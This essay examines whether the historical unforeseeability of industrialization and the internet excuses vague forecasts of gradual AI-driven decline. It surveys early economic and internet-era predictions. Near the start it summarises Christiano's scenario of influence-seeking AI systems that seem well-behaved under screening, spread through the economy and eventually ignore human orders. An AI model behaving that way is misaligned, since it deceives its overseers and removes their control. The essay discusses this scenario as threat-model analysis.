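# The unforeseeability of transformative change as a defence of vague AI forecasts

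## What is the defence, and what objection does it answer?

The unforeseeability defence is an argument about how much detail a forecast of social change must contain, and it comes up in debates over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers in that field expect a slow decline, in which companies and governments keep running but gradually stop serving people. Their accounts tend to leave open which institutions would fail, how and in what decade. Critics object that nobody could ever show such a forecast to be right or wrong. Defenders reply that nobody living before industrialization or the internet could have described how either would reshape institutions, yet both did, so a lack of detail does not discredit a forecast.

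Most accounts of slow decline are structural, explaining the outcome by incentives and competition among many actors rather than by one actor's plan or one event. This makes them hard to picture, because there is no single day on which the decline happens, as there is in older AI-risk stories where a powerful system surprises its makers and seizes control. The best-known recent version is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

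### An early structural account

Much of the debate goes back to *What failure looks like*, a short essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Christiano assumes that businesses and governments deploy AI widely while this problem remains unsolved, and tells two stories about what follows.

The first starts from the difficulty of measuring some goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out messages and count which ones work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder, because no quick count shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens this gap, since it can search through huge numbers of strategies for raising whatever score its trainers choose. People will therefore steer AI systems with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want,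 such as reported crime for actual safety. When a proxy is optimised hard enough, improving it no longer achieves what people wanted. For example, profits rise because firms manipulate their customers and capture their regulators, and complaints about the police fall because the police suppress them.

In Christiano's scenario, people notice and repair the proxies for a while. Then the repair work becomes too complex for human reasoning, and people hand it to the same kind of system. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals. People really are getting richer, and educated observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which a consensus forms that things have gone off the rails.

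Christiano's second story is about systems that pursue influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because good performance gains it influence. Screening for systems that seem well-behaved then favours those that are best at seeming so. These systems spread through the economy mostly by being useful, until a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. People might also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders issue an order one day and find that the automated institutions under them ignore it. He then writes the sentence that matters most here: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." He adds that if machine learning routinely produces influence-seeking systems and people cannot select against them, he expects things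 to go badly.

### Four things a forecast can specify

Calling an account like this "vague" combines several complaints. A forecast can specify a direction, a mechanism, particulars and timing, and it can be precise about one but not another. For example, the sentence on policing predicts that better figures will "eventually" come from a false sense of security, as law enforcement hides its failures, suppresses complaints and coerces citizens.

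| | What it states | In Christiano's sentence on policing |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which way things move | Reported security and actual security drift apart |
| Mechanism | Through what causes | Pressure for good figures leads the police to hide failures and silence complaints |
| Particulars | In what concrete form | Almost nothing: no country, agency or software |
| Timing | When | "Eventually" |

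The timing alone makes the sentence impossible to refute, because a prediction that something will happen eventually is not contradicted by any year in which it doesn't. The mechanism is easier to test. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes a case that needed no advanced AI. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its numbers affect officers' promotion and pay. One year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was only about 40%. Clarke took these claims from a podcast, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a researcher can look for a gap between reported and actual crime, and may not find one.

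A mechanism is checkable when someone has stated a chain of causes and its links have observable effects that could turn out to be absent. A forecast can contain a checkable mechanism without naming any agency or year.

### The vagueness objection

The vagueness objection is that a forecast is too vague about what will happen for anyone to find it right or wrong. Both friendly and hostile readers have raised it. A reviewer who found Christiano's stories compelling still called the post "light on concrete details". Clarke, who thought the post "an excellent and much-needed addition", found the first story "more confusing and nebulous" than the second and "quite thin on some important details".

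One of the two details he had in mind was how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke lists possibilities that range from humans slowly going extinct, much as insects do now, to a world much better than the present one, in which people corrected the proxies along the way and lead fairly worthwhile lives. He thinks Christiano meant something in between. But if careful readers can take the same text to describe a world much worse or much better than today's, the text lacks more than details, because it leaves partly open whether the world would improve or get worse.

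The other was lock-in, that is, why people would be unable to reverse the drift once they saw it. Here Clarke supplied what he found missing, in the form of five mechanisms:

- Competition punishes whoever holds back from using AI.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- Good figures make it honestly unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society loses the skills it would need to do without the systems.
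- The systems themselves work against correction.

Clarke then looked for these mechanisms in climate change, the spread of farming and the British colonisation of New Zealand. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and tools, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. Trade made the Māori better off at first, but by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future, and the Māori could not take back what they had lost. He calls such precedents "far from decisive evidence", which seems right, since he looked for cases that fit and left the search for cases that don't to future work.

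*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) describes an awkward historical case. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving large optimization problems. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

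The vinegar anecdote fits Christiano's first story as well as it fits the view that he is wrong. A man optimized a bad proxy, saw that the result was absurd and stopped. That could be evidence against the story, but it could also belong to its early phase, since Christiano expects people to catch bad proxies "for a while". He doesn't say how to tell when this stops working. In practice, the vagueness objection is that people can agree about every fact of a case and still not know which side it favours.

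Newer accounts have met the same complaint. One commenter on Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment wrote that it lacked an "existence proof", meaning one simple scenario in which each step is plausible. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar critique at greater length. Its main question is how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. Competition would have to be stronger than their interest in staying in control, and according to the critique, the paper's discussion is too abstract for anyone to judge whether it would be.

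In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) calls gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified". He finds that every feedback loop in the Kulveit paper and in a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh reinforces the risk. Neither includes loops that would slow the decline, such as organised opposition or open social conflict, though he thinks history gives every reason to expect them.

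Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) word the objection most harshly, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticise arguments for AI catastrophe in general, and complain that they can find no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies the field. They have a stake in the matter, since they were answering critics who say that their work will destroy the world. The piece first appeared on the website of Mechanize.

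These critics mostly ask about mechanism, and hardly any of them ask for a date. Clarke wanted to know what would make the drift irreversible, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is about how strong the competitive pressure is, and Jedlička asks which social processes would push back. The commenter who wanted an existence proof did ask for particulars, but a "simple caricature scenario" would have been enough, because the aim was to see whether the mechanism could work at all. A reply that excuses only missing particulars and dates would therefore leave most of the objection unanswered.

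### The defence, step by step

The defence seems to appear mostly as a passing remark about how strange the present would have looked to people in the past. Christiano's line about precise visions sounds similar, but his point is about probability. Every detail a forecaster adds is one more thing that can be wrong, which would be true even if there had never been an industrial revolution.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, does appeal to industrialization, in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, he points out, and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. But he offers this as evidence that elites can lose their position, and not as an excuse for leaving things out. Neither of them, then, should have to answer for the full argument, which runs like this:

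1. Industrialization and the internet each reshaped institutions profoundly.
2. Before each of them, nobody could have specified how it would do so.
3. Advanced AI would be a transformation of the same kind.
4. If nobody could have specified a transformation in advance, then missing detail is no evidence against a forecast of it.
5. Therefore missing detail is no evidence against structural accounts of AI-driven decline.

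On the weak reading, the argument is only that missing detail does not count against a forecast. People's other reasons for believing or doubting the forecast are unaffected.

On the strong reading, a loose account deserves belief or action even without a checkable mechanism. Getting there takes a further premise, roughly that people should believe or act on any account whose vagueness is excusable. Put so baldly, the premise is false. Someone could just as well predict that AI will slowly make institutions serve people better, through steps that nobody can specify yet. The same history excuses that forecast too, and the two cannot both deserve belief. (The economist Tyler Cowen uses the same precedent to reach a far more hopeful conclusion about AI.)

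A little probability theory makes the difference exact. Observing that a forecast lacks detail should change the odds on it by the ratio

P(no detail | the forecast is true) / P(no detail | the forecast is false).

If true forecasts of great transformations would have lacked detail as often as false ones, the ratio is 1 and missing detail doesn't change the odds. On the weak reading, the ratio is close to 1. Missing detail would support a forecast only if the ratio were above 1, and the five steps give no reason to think it is.

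Someone who holds the strong reading would do better to argue only that we should prepare for decline, not that we should believe it will happen. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. If the possible loss is large enough, a modest probability of decline could justify precautions long before anyone can describe the decline in detail. This argument is reasonable, but it needs a probability, and the history of industrialization does not supply one. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but an estimate for AI-driven decline would have to rest on a reason to think that the causes at work lead to decline, which requires a mechanism.

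### Which premises need testing

The first two premises are historical. Few people would dispute the first. The argument depends mostly on the second, which assumes that direction, mechanism, particulars and timing are either all foreseeable or all unforeseeable, though people may be able to foresee some and not others. Old books and speeches can show whether people before industrialization, or before the internet, got any of the four right. A few correct forecasts would be weak evidence of foresight, because some of thousands of guesses come true by luck. It therefore also matters how often forecasts succeed when somebody records them all beforehand and scores them afterwards. Even a record of complete failure would show only that people did not foresee these changes. To show that they could not have, the defence must also explain why the necessary knowledge was unavailable to them.

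The third premise is an analogy between past transformations and AI, and it can also undermine the accounts it is meant to protect. Jedlička also appeals to a history full of "unexpected" turns, but he uses it to question whether a decline would continue in one direction without branching or reversing. If great transformations are unforeseeable in every respect, then so is their direction, which is the main thing a structural account offers.

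The fourth premise is a matter of logic, so historical records can't settle it. It looks sound as long as people apply it to one part of a forecast at a time. If nobody could have known the dates, a forecast loses nothing by omitting them. But if people in the past could work out mechanisms while getting the dates wrong, then a forecaster who was right about AI could probably have supplied a mechanism. In that case, the ratio for a missing mechanism falls below 1, and the omission counts against the forecast. Clarke's post is a small piece of evidence on this point. He reports about 70 hours of focused work on it, mostly during a summer fellowship. His five mechanisms may or may not be the right ones, but it was clearly possible to write them down in advance.

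## What did people foresee about industrialization?

Between 1776 and 1821, four of the best-known writers on the British economy predicted what manufacturing would do to society. Adam Smith and Robert Owen expected the new kinds of work to damage the people who did it. Thomas Malthus expected population growth to keep the poor poor, and David Ricardo worked out how a machine could leave its owner no worse off while putting workers out of a job. All four explained their reasoning, so we can check which parts were right. The results don't fit the claim that nobody could have foreseen how industrialization would change society, though Smith, Malthus and Ricardo missed the most important change.

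### Damage to the worker

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith warned about the division of labour, though he is better known for praising it. When a job is split into small steps, each worker does only one or two of them. Smith argued that people's minds develop through their work, and that someone who repeats a simple operation all day never meets a difficulty, so he has no reason to think about how to overcome one. He gradually loses the habit of thinking and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible" for a person to be. Smith added that such a worker cannot judge his country's interests or defend it in war. He predicted that most people in every advanced society would end up like this unless the government "takes some pains to prevent it".

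In this passage, Smith describes a mechanism but gives no dates and doesn't name the trades that would suffer most. It is hard to tell whether he was right, because nobody measured British workers' understanding before and after industrialization. He probably exaggerated how many people it would affect. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, according to Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Workers also remained interested in politics. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Governments did eventually take pains to prevent this harm, by paying for schools, so the worst version of Smith's prediction was never tested.

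Robert Owen, the manager and part owner of a cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, argued in his 1815 pamphlet *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System* that the spread of manufacturing "generates a new character in its inhabitants", and that the harm would be permanent unless Parliament stepped in. He mainly blamed competition. As more firms entered a trade, profits became harder to make, and employers pushed their workers harder. Workers moved from one employer to the next until only money connected the two sides. Parents sent children of seven or eight to the mill from six in the morning until eight at night, with an hour off at noon. These children grew up without schooling or healthy recreation, and many of them learned to drink.

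Owen says that people should not be blamed for the bad character that such a system gives them. His pamphlet is therefore a structural account, like the modern ones about AI, but much more specific than most of them. He writes that thirty years earlier, even poor parents thought 14 was early enough for a child to start regular work, and a working day lasted 12 hours including meals. By 1815 mills were running for 14 or 15 hours a day. Owen wanted a law that cut the day to 12 hours, kept young children out of the mills and provided schooling at public expense. He doubted that the shorter day would make goods much more expensive, a prediction anyone could check by comparing mills. If it did, a law covering every mill would pass the cost to consumers instead of ruining the more humane owners.

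Parliament passed a weak version in 1819. It barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under 16 to 12 hours' work a day, but it created no paid inspectors. Owen had lobbied for a law since 1815, and the concessions to industrialists disappointed him. The Factory Act of 1833 covered most other textile mills, limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week, required some schooling and provided for inspectors.

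These laws make Owen's main prediction hard to score. He said that the harm would be permanent unless the law intervened, and it did. A conditional forecast like this can succeed as a warning and so become impossible to check. His claim that competition kept conditions bad while the law was weak can be checked, and it looks largely right, though his account of bad conditions in 1815 was a description rather than a prediction.

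Owen also made two predictions that do have clear answers. He thought it "highly probable" that British exports had peaked and would now gradually shrink. But Britain went from importing 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, and its mills turned most of that cotton into goods for sale at home and abroad. He also predicted that supporters of the new Corn Law, which kept grain prices high, would "ere long" see that they had to repeal it. Parliament repealed it in 1846, 31 years later. Owen was right about the repeal, but "ere long" could have meant almost any date.

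### Population and wages

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that no society could permanently free its poor from want. He thought that a population with plenty of food doubles every 25 years, as that of the United States had done, while food production could at best rise by the same fixed amount every 25 years. He put Britain's population at seven million, so after *n* periods of 25 years there would be 7 × 2ⁿ million people and food for 7 × (1 + *n*) million. After a century (*n* = 4), there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

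Malthus didn't expect Britain to have 112 million people. His point was that something must hold the population down, and he described how it would happen:

1. When times are good, people marry earlier and the population grows faster than the food supply.
2. More workers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise.
3. Hardship discourages marriage, and the population stops growing.
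4. Cheap labour encourages farmers to cultivate more land, until there is enough food again and the cycle restarts.

Malthus admitted that even "the most penetrating mind" might struggle to calculate how long a population cycle lasts, because wars, harvests and new inventions would disturb it. But he listed the records that would reveal one, so his mechanism could be checked even though he gave no timing: the number of marriages relative to the number of adults, death rates among the children of the poorest, and what a day's wages could really buy.

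Malthus thought manufacturing would not rescue the poor. If a country grows rich by making silks and lace, employers may pay higher wages, but the food supply doesn't grow, so food prices rise too. More people also end up working in "close and unwholesome rooms", in jobs that depend on fashion. When customers switched from shoe buckles to shoe-strings, he wrote, thousands of workers had to live on charity.

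Some of what people foresaw was accurate. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite a report that 7,095 people shared 33 privies in parts of Manchester, and they note that mortality rose from the 1820s. But the main mechanism people expected, in which population growth lowers wages, did not hold. Crafts uses statistical models of the earlier English economy to estimate what should have happened. That economy could support population growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, which left it about 35% larger than the sustainable path. In the past, each extra 1% of population had lowered wages by about 0.7%, so wages should have fallen by about 25%. Instead, real earnings (earnings adjusted for prices) rose by 11.6%.

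Malthus described the economy of previous centuries fairly well, but it was ceasing to work that way by the time he published. People can say this with some confidence because he explained what to measure.

### Ricardo's machine

The first two editions of David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* did not discuss how machines might hurt workers. He added a chapter on the subject, "On Machinery", to the third edition in 1821. In 1819 he had told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In the new chapter he says he was wrong, and that replacing workers with machines is often very harmful to them. He had assumed that whatever raised the income of owners would also raise a country's total output, but a numerical example convinced him that the two could move in opposite directions.

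A capitalist has £20,000 of capital. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries, enough to support his workers for a year. He pays them £13,000 in wages, which they spend on the necessaries. Over the year they produce new necessaries worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000, a 10% profit on his capital, and can employ the same workers again with the remaining £13,000.

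One year, he has half the workers build a machine. He pays everyone as usual, so nobody suffers yet. By the end of the year they have built a machine worth £7,500, but the other half have made only £7,500 worth of necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000 out of that, which leaves £5,500. His capital is still worth £20,000 (£7,000 + £7,500 + £5,500), but only £5,500 of it can pay wages.

From then on, the machine and a smaller workforce need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the £5,500 and give him his £2,000.

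| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The owner still earns £2,000, which buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper, so he has no reason to care that total output has halved. Total wages have fallen by 58%, though nobody has been greedy or foolish. Ricardo concludes that workers who feared machinery were not simply prejudiced or mistaken.

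Ricardo's example is the kind of "existence proof" that the commenter on gradual disempowerment asked for, a simple case in which every step is plausible. It shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is. Ricardo thought the example exaggerated. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings. He added that cheaper goods would let owners save more, and that these savings "must soon create a fund" large enough to employ everyone again. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody in Britain. In the chapter, he names no industry that was about to suffer and gives no date for the recovery beyond "soon".

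Mechanical spinning at first helped handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, because it made yarn cheap and created more weaving work. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, many economists generalized from this and assumed that machinery would always be harmless. Then the power loom brought weaving into factories. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of basic foods in 1797–1804, but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

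Ricardo was right that machinery could hurt workers, but in his example they lose their jobs. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their pay collapsed. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, which seems too few to explain the whole fall in pay. Overcrowding was probably part of the cause, because weaving was easy to learn and the good years had attracted thousands of people to it.

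John Barton saw the danger before Ricardo did. In 1817, having just published a book on the condition of the labouring classes, he wrote to Ricardo arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument. He changed his mind after he entered Parliament and sat on a committee that heard how many workers could not earn a living. He therefore knew of the mechanism before he believed in it, but had lacked a reason to take it seriously.

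### What happened to wages

The most famous estimates for British workers as a whole come from Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor.

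Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested much of these profits, and after about 1850 there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. This resembles Ricardo's remark that savings would "soon" restore the demand for labour, although it took several decades. But Ricardo doesn't deserve full credit for foreseeing this because, as Allen points out, he and Malthus both expected population growth to push wages back towards subsistence in the long run.

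Crafts disputes most of this picture. He recalculates Allen's figures for 1780–1840 and finds that output per worker rose by 39% and real wages by 18%. Other economic historians estimate that wages rose much more, by 35% (Humphries and Weisdorf) or 46.5% (Clark), although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data.

Crafts disagrees with Allen mainly about how much of the national income went to workers. Allen estimates that labour's share fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60.2%. They differ mostly because they adjust wages for different prices. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought, such as food, shows how well they lived, but measuring their share of the national income requires comparing wages with the prices of everything the country produced. Wages look better in the second comparison because British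 manufactured goods were getting much cheaper. Crafts finds that profits did take a larger share, but at the expense of landowners' rents. He thinks the striking thing about the period is how slowly everything grew, including output.

This argument continues in debates about AI. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) uses the weavers to warn that higher productivity does not always help workers. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, replies in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that the story of a long wage stagnation is contested at best. Both can be right, because average wages can rise slowly while several hundred thousand weavers face disaster. Even Crafts calls the effect of machines on some workers "devastating".

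Two centuries later, with far better data than Ricardo had, economic historians still disagree about whether labour's share of income fell. So if a forecaster says only that ordinary people will lose out, we may not be able to tell, even in hindsight, whether the forecast was right. Ricardo's chapter is easier to assess because he distinguished profits, total output and employment, and we can check each separately.

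### The growth they ruled out

The historian E. A. Wrigley thinks the classical economists (Smith, Malthus and Ricardo) missed the most important feature of the industrial revolution. In a column for VoxEU, he defines that feature as growth that continued decade after decade, fast enough to double output at least every half-century. In his chapter *The classical economists* (2016), he writes that prolonged rapid growth seemed "an idle fancy" to people living through these changes.

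Classical economists had a good argument that growth would eventually stop. Production needs labour, capital and land. People can increase labour and capital, but the amount of land is fixed, and before industrialization almost everything came from it, including food, wool and timber. Even iron depended on land, because smelting needed charcoal, which came from trees. To produce more, people had to farm worse land or farm the same land more intensively. Either way, each extra worker or pound of capital would eventually add less output, until growth stopped. Ricardo wrote that the laws of nature would make this condition permanent.

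Coal removed the limit because it contains energy that plants captured over millions of years, so burning it requires no extra woodland. Once steam engines could turn heat into motion, coal could also replace muscle power. Coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the 1700s, and 92% in the 1850s.

Coal already provided half of Britain's energy decades before Smith wrote, so the economists could have noticed that land was becoming less of a limit on growth. Their mistake is more understandable given how little coal was used to drive machines. Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution reached 0.41 points a year in 1850–1870, roughly a century after James Watt patented his engine. Someone in 1815 could have known that Britain burned a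 lot of coal and still had little evidence that coal would transform the whole economy.

Wrigley's point is the best historical evidence for the unforeseeability defence, because three brilliant classical economists got the direction of change wrong and not just the details. They expected growth to stop, and it sped up. But this doesn't help someone who wants to predict a decline without explaining it. The economists' own forecast was pessimistic, and it failed because a cause they had left out became more important than the one they had described. A modern forecast of decline could fail in the same way.

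### What counts as "in advance"?

A defender could object that Owen and Ricardo weren't forecasting, because they wrote when industrialization was well under way. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and weavers had been losing income for years before Ricardo changed his mind. On this view, a fair test would be based on what someone could have said in 1750.

None of the four texts can answer that objection, since even the earliest, Smith's, dates from 1776. The objection is also right that some of the apparent successes described existing conditions. Owen was reporting on children working in the mills, and Ricardo deserves little credit for predicting the weavers' misery when Parliament had already heard about it.

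However, industrialization happened gradually, so it makes more sense to ask of each prediction whether its outcome had already happened. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and at least 100,000 in 1833, so most of the mechanization of weaving was still to come when Owen published. So were the repeal of the Corn Laws, effective factory inspection and the sustained rise in wages. Ricardo had not named threshing machines, but they later harmed workers in the way his chapter said machines could. As they spread, they took away winter work from farm labourers, who rioted in the "Captain Swing" disturbances of 1830–1832.

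People in 2026 are much more like observers in 1815 than those in 1750, because AI already exists, companies use it every day, and researchers can study its first effects on work. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Niall Kishtainy (2025) says that AI has so far contributed modestly to productivity and thinks that its full effect will require new ways of organizing work. Even if he was right at the time, the comparison with 1815 holds, because steam had also added almost nothing to productivity by then, and Owen could still see how competition was changing the mills.

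The comparison is weaker for AI that could do nearly all human work, since no society has ever had such a technology. British wages recovered after about 1850 partly because industry created new tasks for people, and wages might not recover that way again if machines could also do the new tasks. In that respect, people in 2026 may be closer to the position of people in 1750. But Ricardo, who had never seen such a machine, wrote in an 1821 letter that nobody would want to hire workers if machines could do everything workers did (quoted in Acemoglu and Johnson).

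Most AI forecasts today are better compared with what an observer in Owen's position could say about industrialization. He could explain why things were getting worse, what would stop it and what to measure, though he could not say when it would happen and could be badly wrong about the wider economy. The defence that transformative change is unforeseeable is most convincing when people instead imagine someone in 1750 trying to describe a factory town.

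Four famous writers are not a random sample, and people may remember them partly because some of what they wrote came true. Their record can show that some foresight was possible, but not how often people achieved it. Ricardo would count as a failure on machinery if he had stopped revising his book in 1819. The scores below are judgements about the predictions discussed above.

| | Direction | Mechanism | Particulars | Timing |
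|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1776 | Unclear: he exaggerated how many people would suffer, and nobody measured the harm | Clear, but never properly tested | Few | None |
| Malthus, 1798 | Roughly right about slow wage growth at first, wrong after about 1840 | Checkable, and wrong for the new economy | Right about crowded, unhealthy conditions | None for his cycles |
| Owen, 1815 | Largely right about harm without effective laws, wrong about exports | Largely right about competition between mills | Good on hours and the Corn Laws | Only "ere long" and "sooner or later" |
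| Ricardo, 1821 | Right for some workers, disputed for labour as a whole | Right that machines could cut demand for labour, but a poor fit for the weavers | None: he invented the figures | Wrong: recovery was not "soon" |

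## What did people foresee about the internet?

By 1995, researchers had spent more than twenty years working out how cheap information would change institutions. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon argued that plentiful information makes attention scarce. In 1986 three MIT researchers predicted that companies would do less in-house and buy more from others. Ten years later, two more MIT researchers identified the conditions under which the internet would divide people into like-minded groups. All of them explained why they expected these effects, so others could later check the causes as well as the results.

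### Scarce attention

Simon explained his idea with his neighbours' rabbits, which had multiplied from a single pair. Rabbits eat lettuce, so a world with plenty of rabbits is short of lettuce. Similarly, information uses up its recipients' attention, so a world with plenty of information is short of attention. *Information and Attention* notes that the abundant information of 1971 came from broadcast television and photocopiers.

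Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints some of what Simon thought would follow. He argued that the people who receive information bear most of its burden, since reading the *New York Times* takes time as well as money. His rule for designing organizations was that a new computer system or department saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. An information system for managers should therefore reduce the time they spend receiving information, even if that means showing them less.

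The web soon made information far more plentiful. By May 1996 the search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million articles and web pages. In *Electronic Communities*, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) calculated that someone reading a page every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need over five years to get through one month's new listings.

Simon's main claim was safe because people have a fixed number of waking hours. If the amount to read grows much faster than they can read, the average page gets less attention. He would have been wrong only if filters had become so good that nobody felt the shortage, which his own design rule was meant to achieve. In these passages he doesn't discuss who would build filters for the public or how the builders would make money from them.

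Simon made a riskier prediction when he said that common sense would protect people from "the worst features of their information environment". His father had taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, because a day's delay gives people time to find the flaw in an argument. That advice works if the salesman leaves, but it is less reassuring when people carry phones on which they can see the sales pitch at any time.

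### From firms to markets

In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) compared the costs to a company of making a part and buying it. Outside suppliers usually produce more cheaply because they spread the cost of their equipment over many customers. But buying takes more coordination, since the company has to find suppliers, describe what it wants and guard against being cheated. Computers reduce the cost of coordination in both cases by making it cheaper to communicate and process information. Malone and colleagues expected this to help buying more than making, because coordination was the main disadvantage of buying.

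Suppose a carmaker can make a part for $100 plus $10 to coordinate the work, or buy it for $80 plus $40 to deal with the supplier. Making the part is cheaper, at $110 against $120, so the company makes it. If computers halve both coordination costs, making the part costs $105 and buying it costs $100, so the company buys it instead.

Malone and colleagues' most surprising prediction, by their own account, was an overall shift from decisions inside firms to transactions between them. They expected the shift to be weakest for products that are complicated to describe and made for one particular customer, because the buyer does better to work closely with a single supplier or keep the work in-house.

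Their main example was airline booking. United Airlines gave travel agents a computer system that could book only United flights. American Airlines responded with a system that covered every airline but listed American's flights first, and United copied it. Eventually other airlines and the regulator forced both companies to remove the bias. United and American then charged their rivals a significant fee for the service. Meanwhile, the share of bookings made through travel agents rose from 35% to 70%.

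Malone and colleagues thought other industries would follow the same path. They advised companies to consider running electronic markets, because a market's owner can earn money from other people's sales. They also worried that these markets would offer buyers too many choices, and suggested that "automated buyers' agents" could compare flights by price, departure time and whether a window seat was free. These ideas were quite specific for 1986. A researcher could check, for example, whether the owners of online marketplaces list their own products first, and whether competitors or regulators make them stop.

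### Smaller firms, then larger ones

At first, the evidence supported the prediction. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, compared US industries between 1976 and 1989 using four measures of firm size, including sales and employees per firm. In industries that invested more in information technology, the average firm later became smaller, and the decline was steepest two to three years after the investment. *Do Large Firms Become Smaller by Using Information Technology?*, by Im and colleagues, used nine years of data on individual firms and reached a similar conclusion. Lorin Hitt tested the prediction more directly in 1999 and found that, among 549 large companies, those using more information technology did fewer production steps themselves.

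Then the trend reversed. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used confidential census data to study about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. When a firm spent 1% more per worker on information technology, its sales were about 0.1% higher. For the average firm in the sample, with annual sales above $1 billion, that is over a million dollars. The number of employees rose less, and that increase disappeared under stricter methods. The paper calls this pattern "scale without mass" because firms sell more without hiring many more people.

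Successful firms can afford more computers, so higher sales could lead to more computer use, rather than the reverse. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of workers in each industry who sat down to do their jobs in 2000. People at desks tend to use computers, so industries with many of them probably adopted new technology earlier. A firm's size in 2010 could hardly have affected how many people in its industry sat down to work a decade earlier. The results still suggested that information technology increased sales. However, desk-based industries such as finance may have favoured large firms for other reasons, in which case the method would overstate technology's effect.

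The effect on whole industries was small. A 1% rise in spending per worker was associated with a 0.01% rise in the share of sales held by the four largest firms. At that rate, doubling that spending would raise their share by less than 1% of its starting level. Information technology may have helped large firms grow, but these figures don't show that it explains most of their growth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also explain why the earlier reasoning was wrong. Malone and colleagues had assumed that cheaper coordination would mostly help markets. But over the last two decades, company-wide software and cloud computing have made it much cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm. Managers at headquarters can monitor distant branches and send them instructions, and a firm can find its most efficient branch and copy that branch's methods everywhere else. CVS, a pharmacy chain, did this across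 thousands of shops. Walmart used computers to manage its supplies and repeat its methods in new stores, and its market share grew from 9% in 1987 to about 30% in 2000.

In the carmaker example, buying the part had become cheaper than making it, at $100 against $105. Suppose the company now copies the methods of its best factory, cutting its production cost from $100 to $90, while better software cuts its internal coordination cost from $5 to $3. Making the part now costs $93, so the company reopens its workshop. Malone and colleagues' comparison still works, but they were wrong about which cost would fall the most.

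Firm size is an imperfect test of the predicted shift to markets, because a company can sell far more while buying most of its parts from suppliers. If sales grow and employment hardly does, some of the extra work may have moved to those suppliers. The later evidence therefore refutes the idea that computers make firms smaller, but only casts doubt on the shift to markets.

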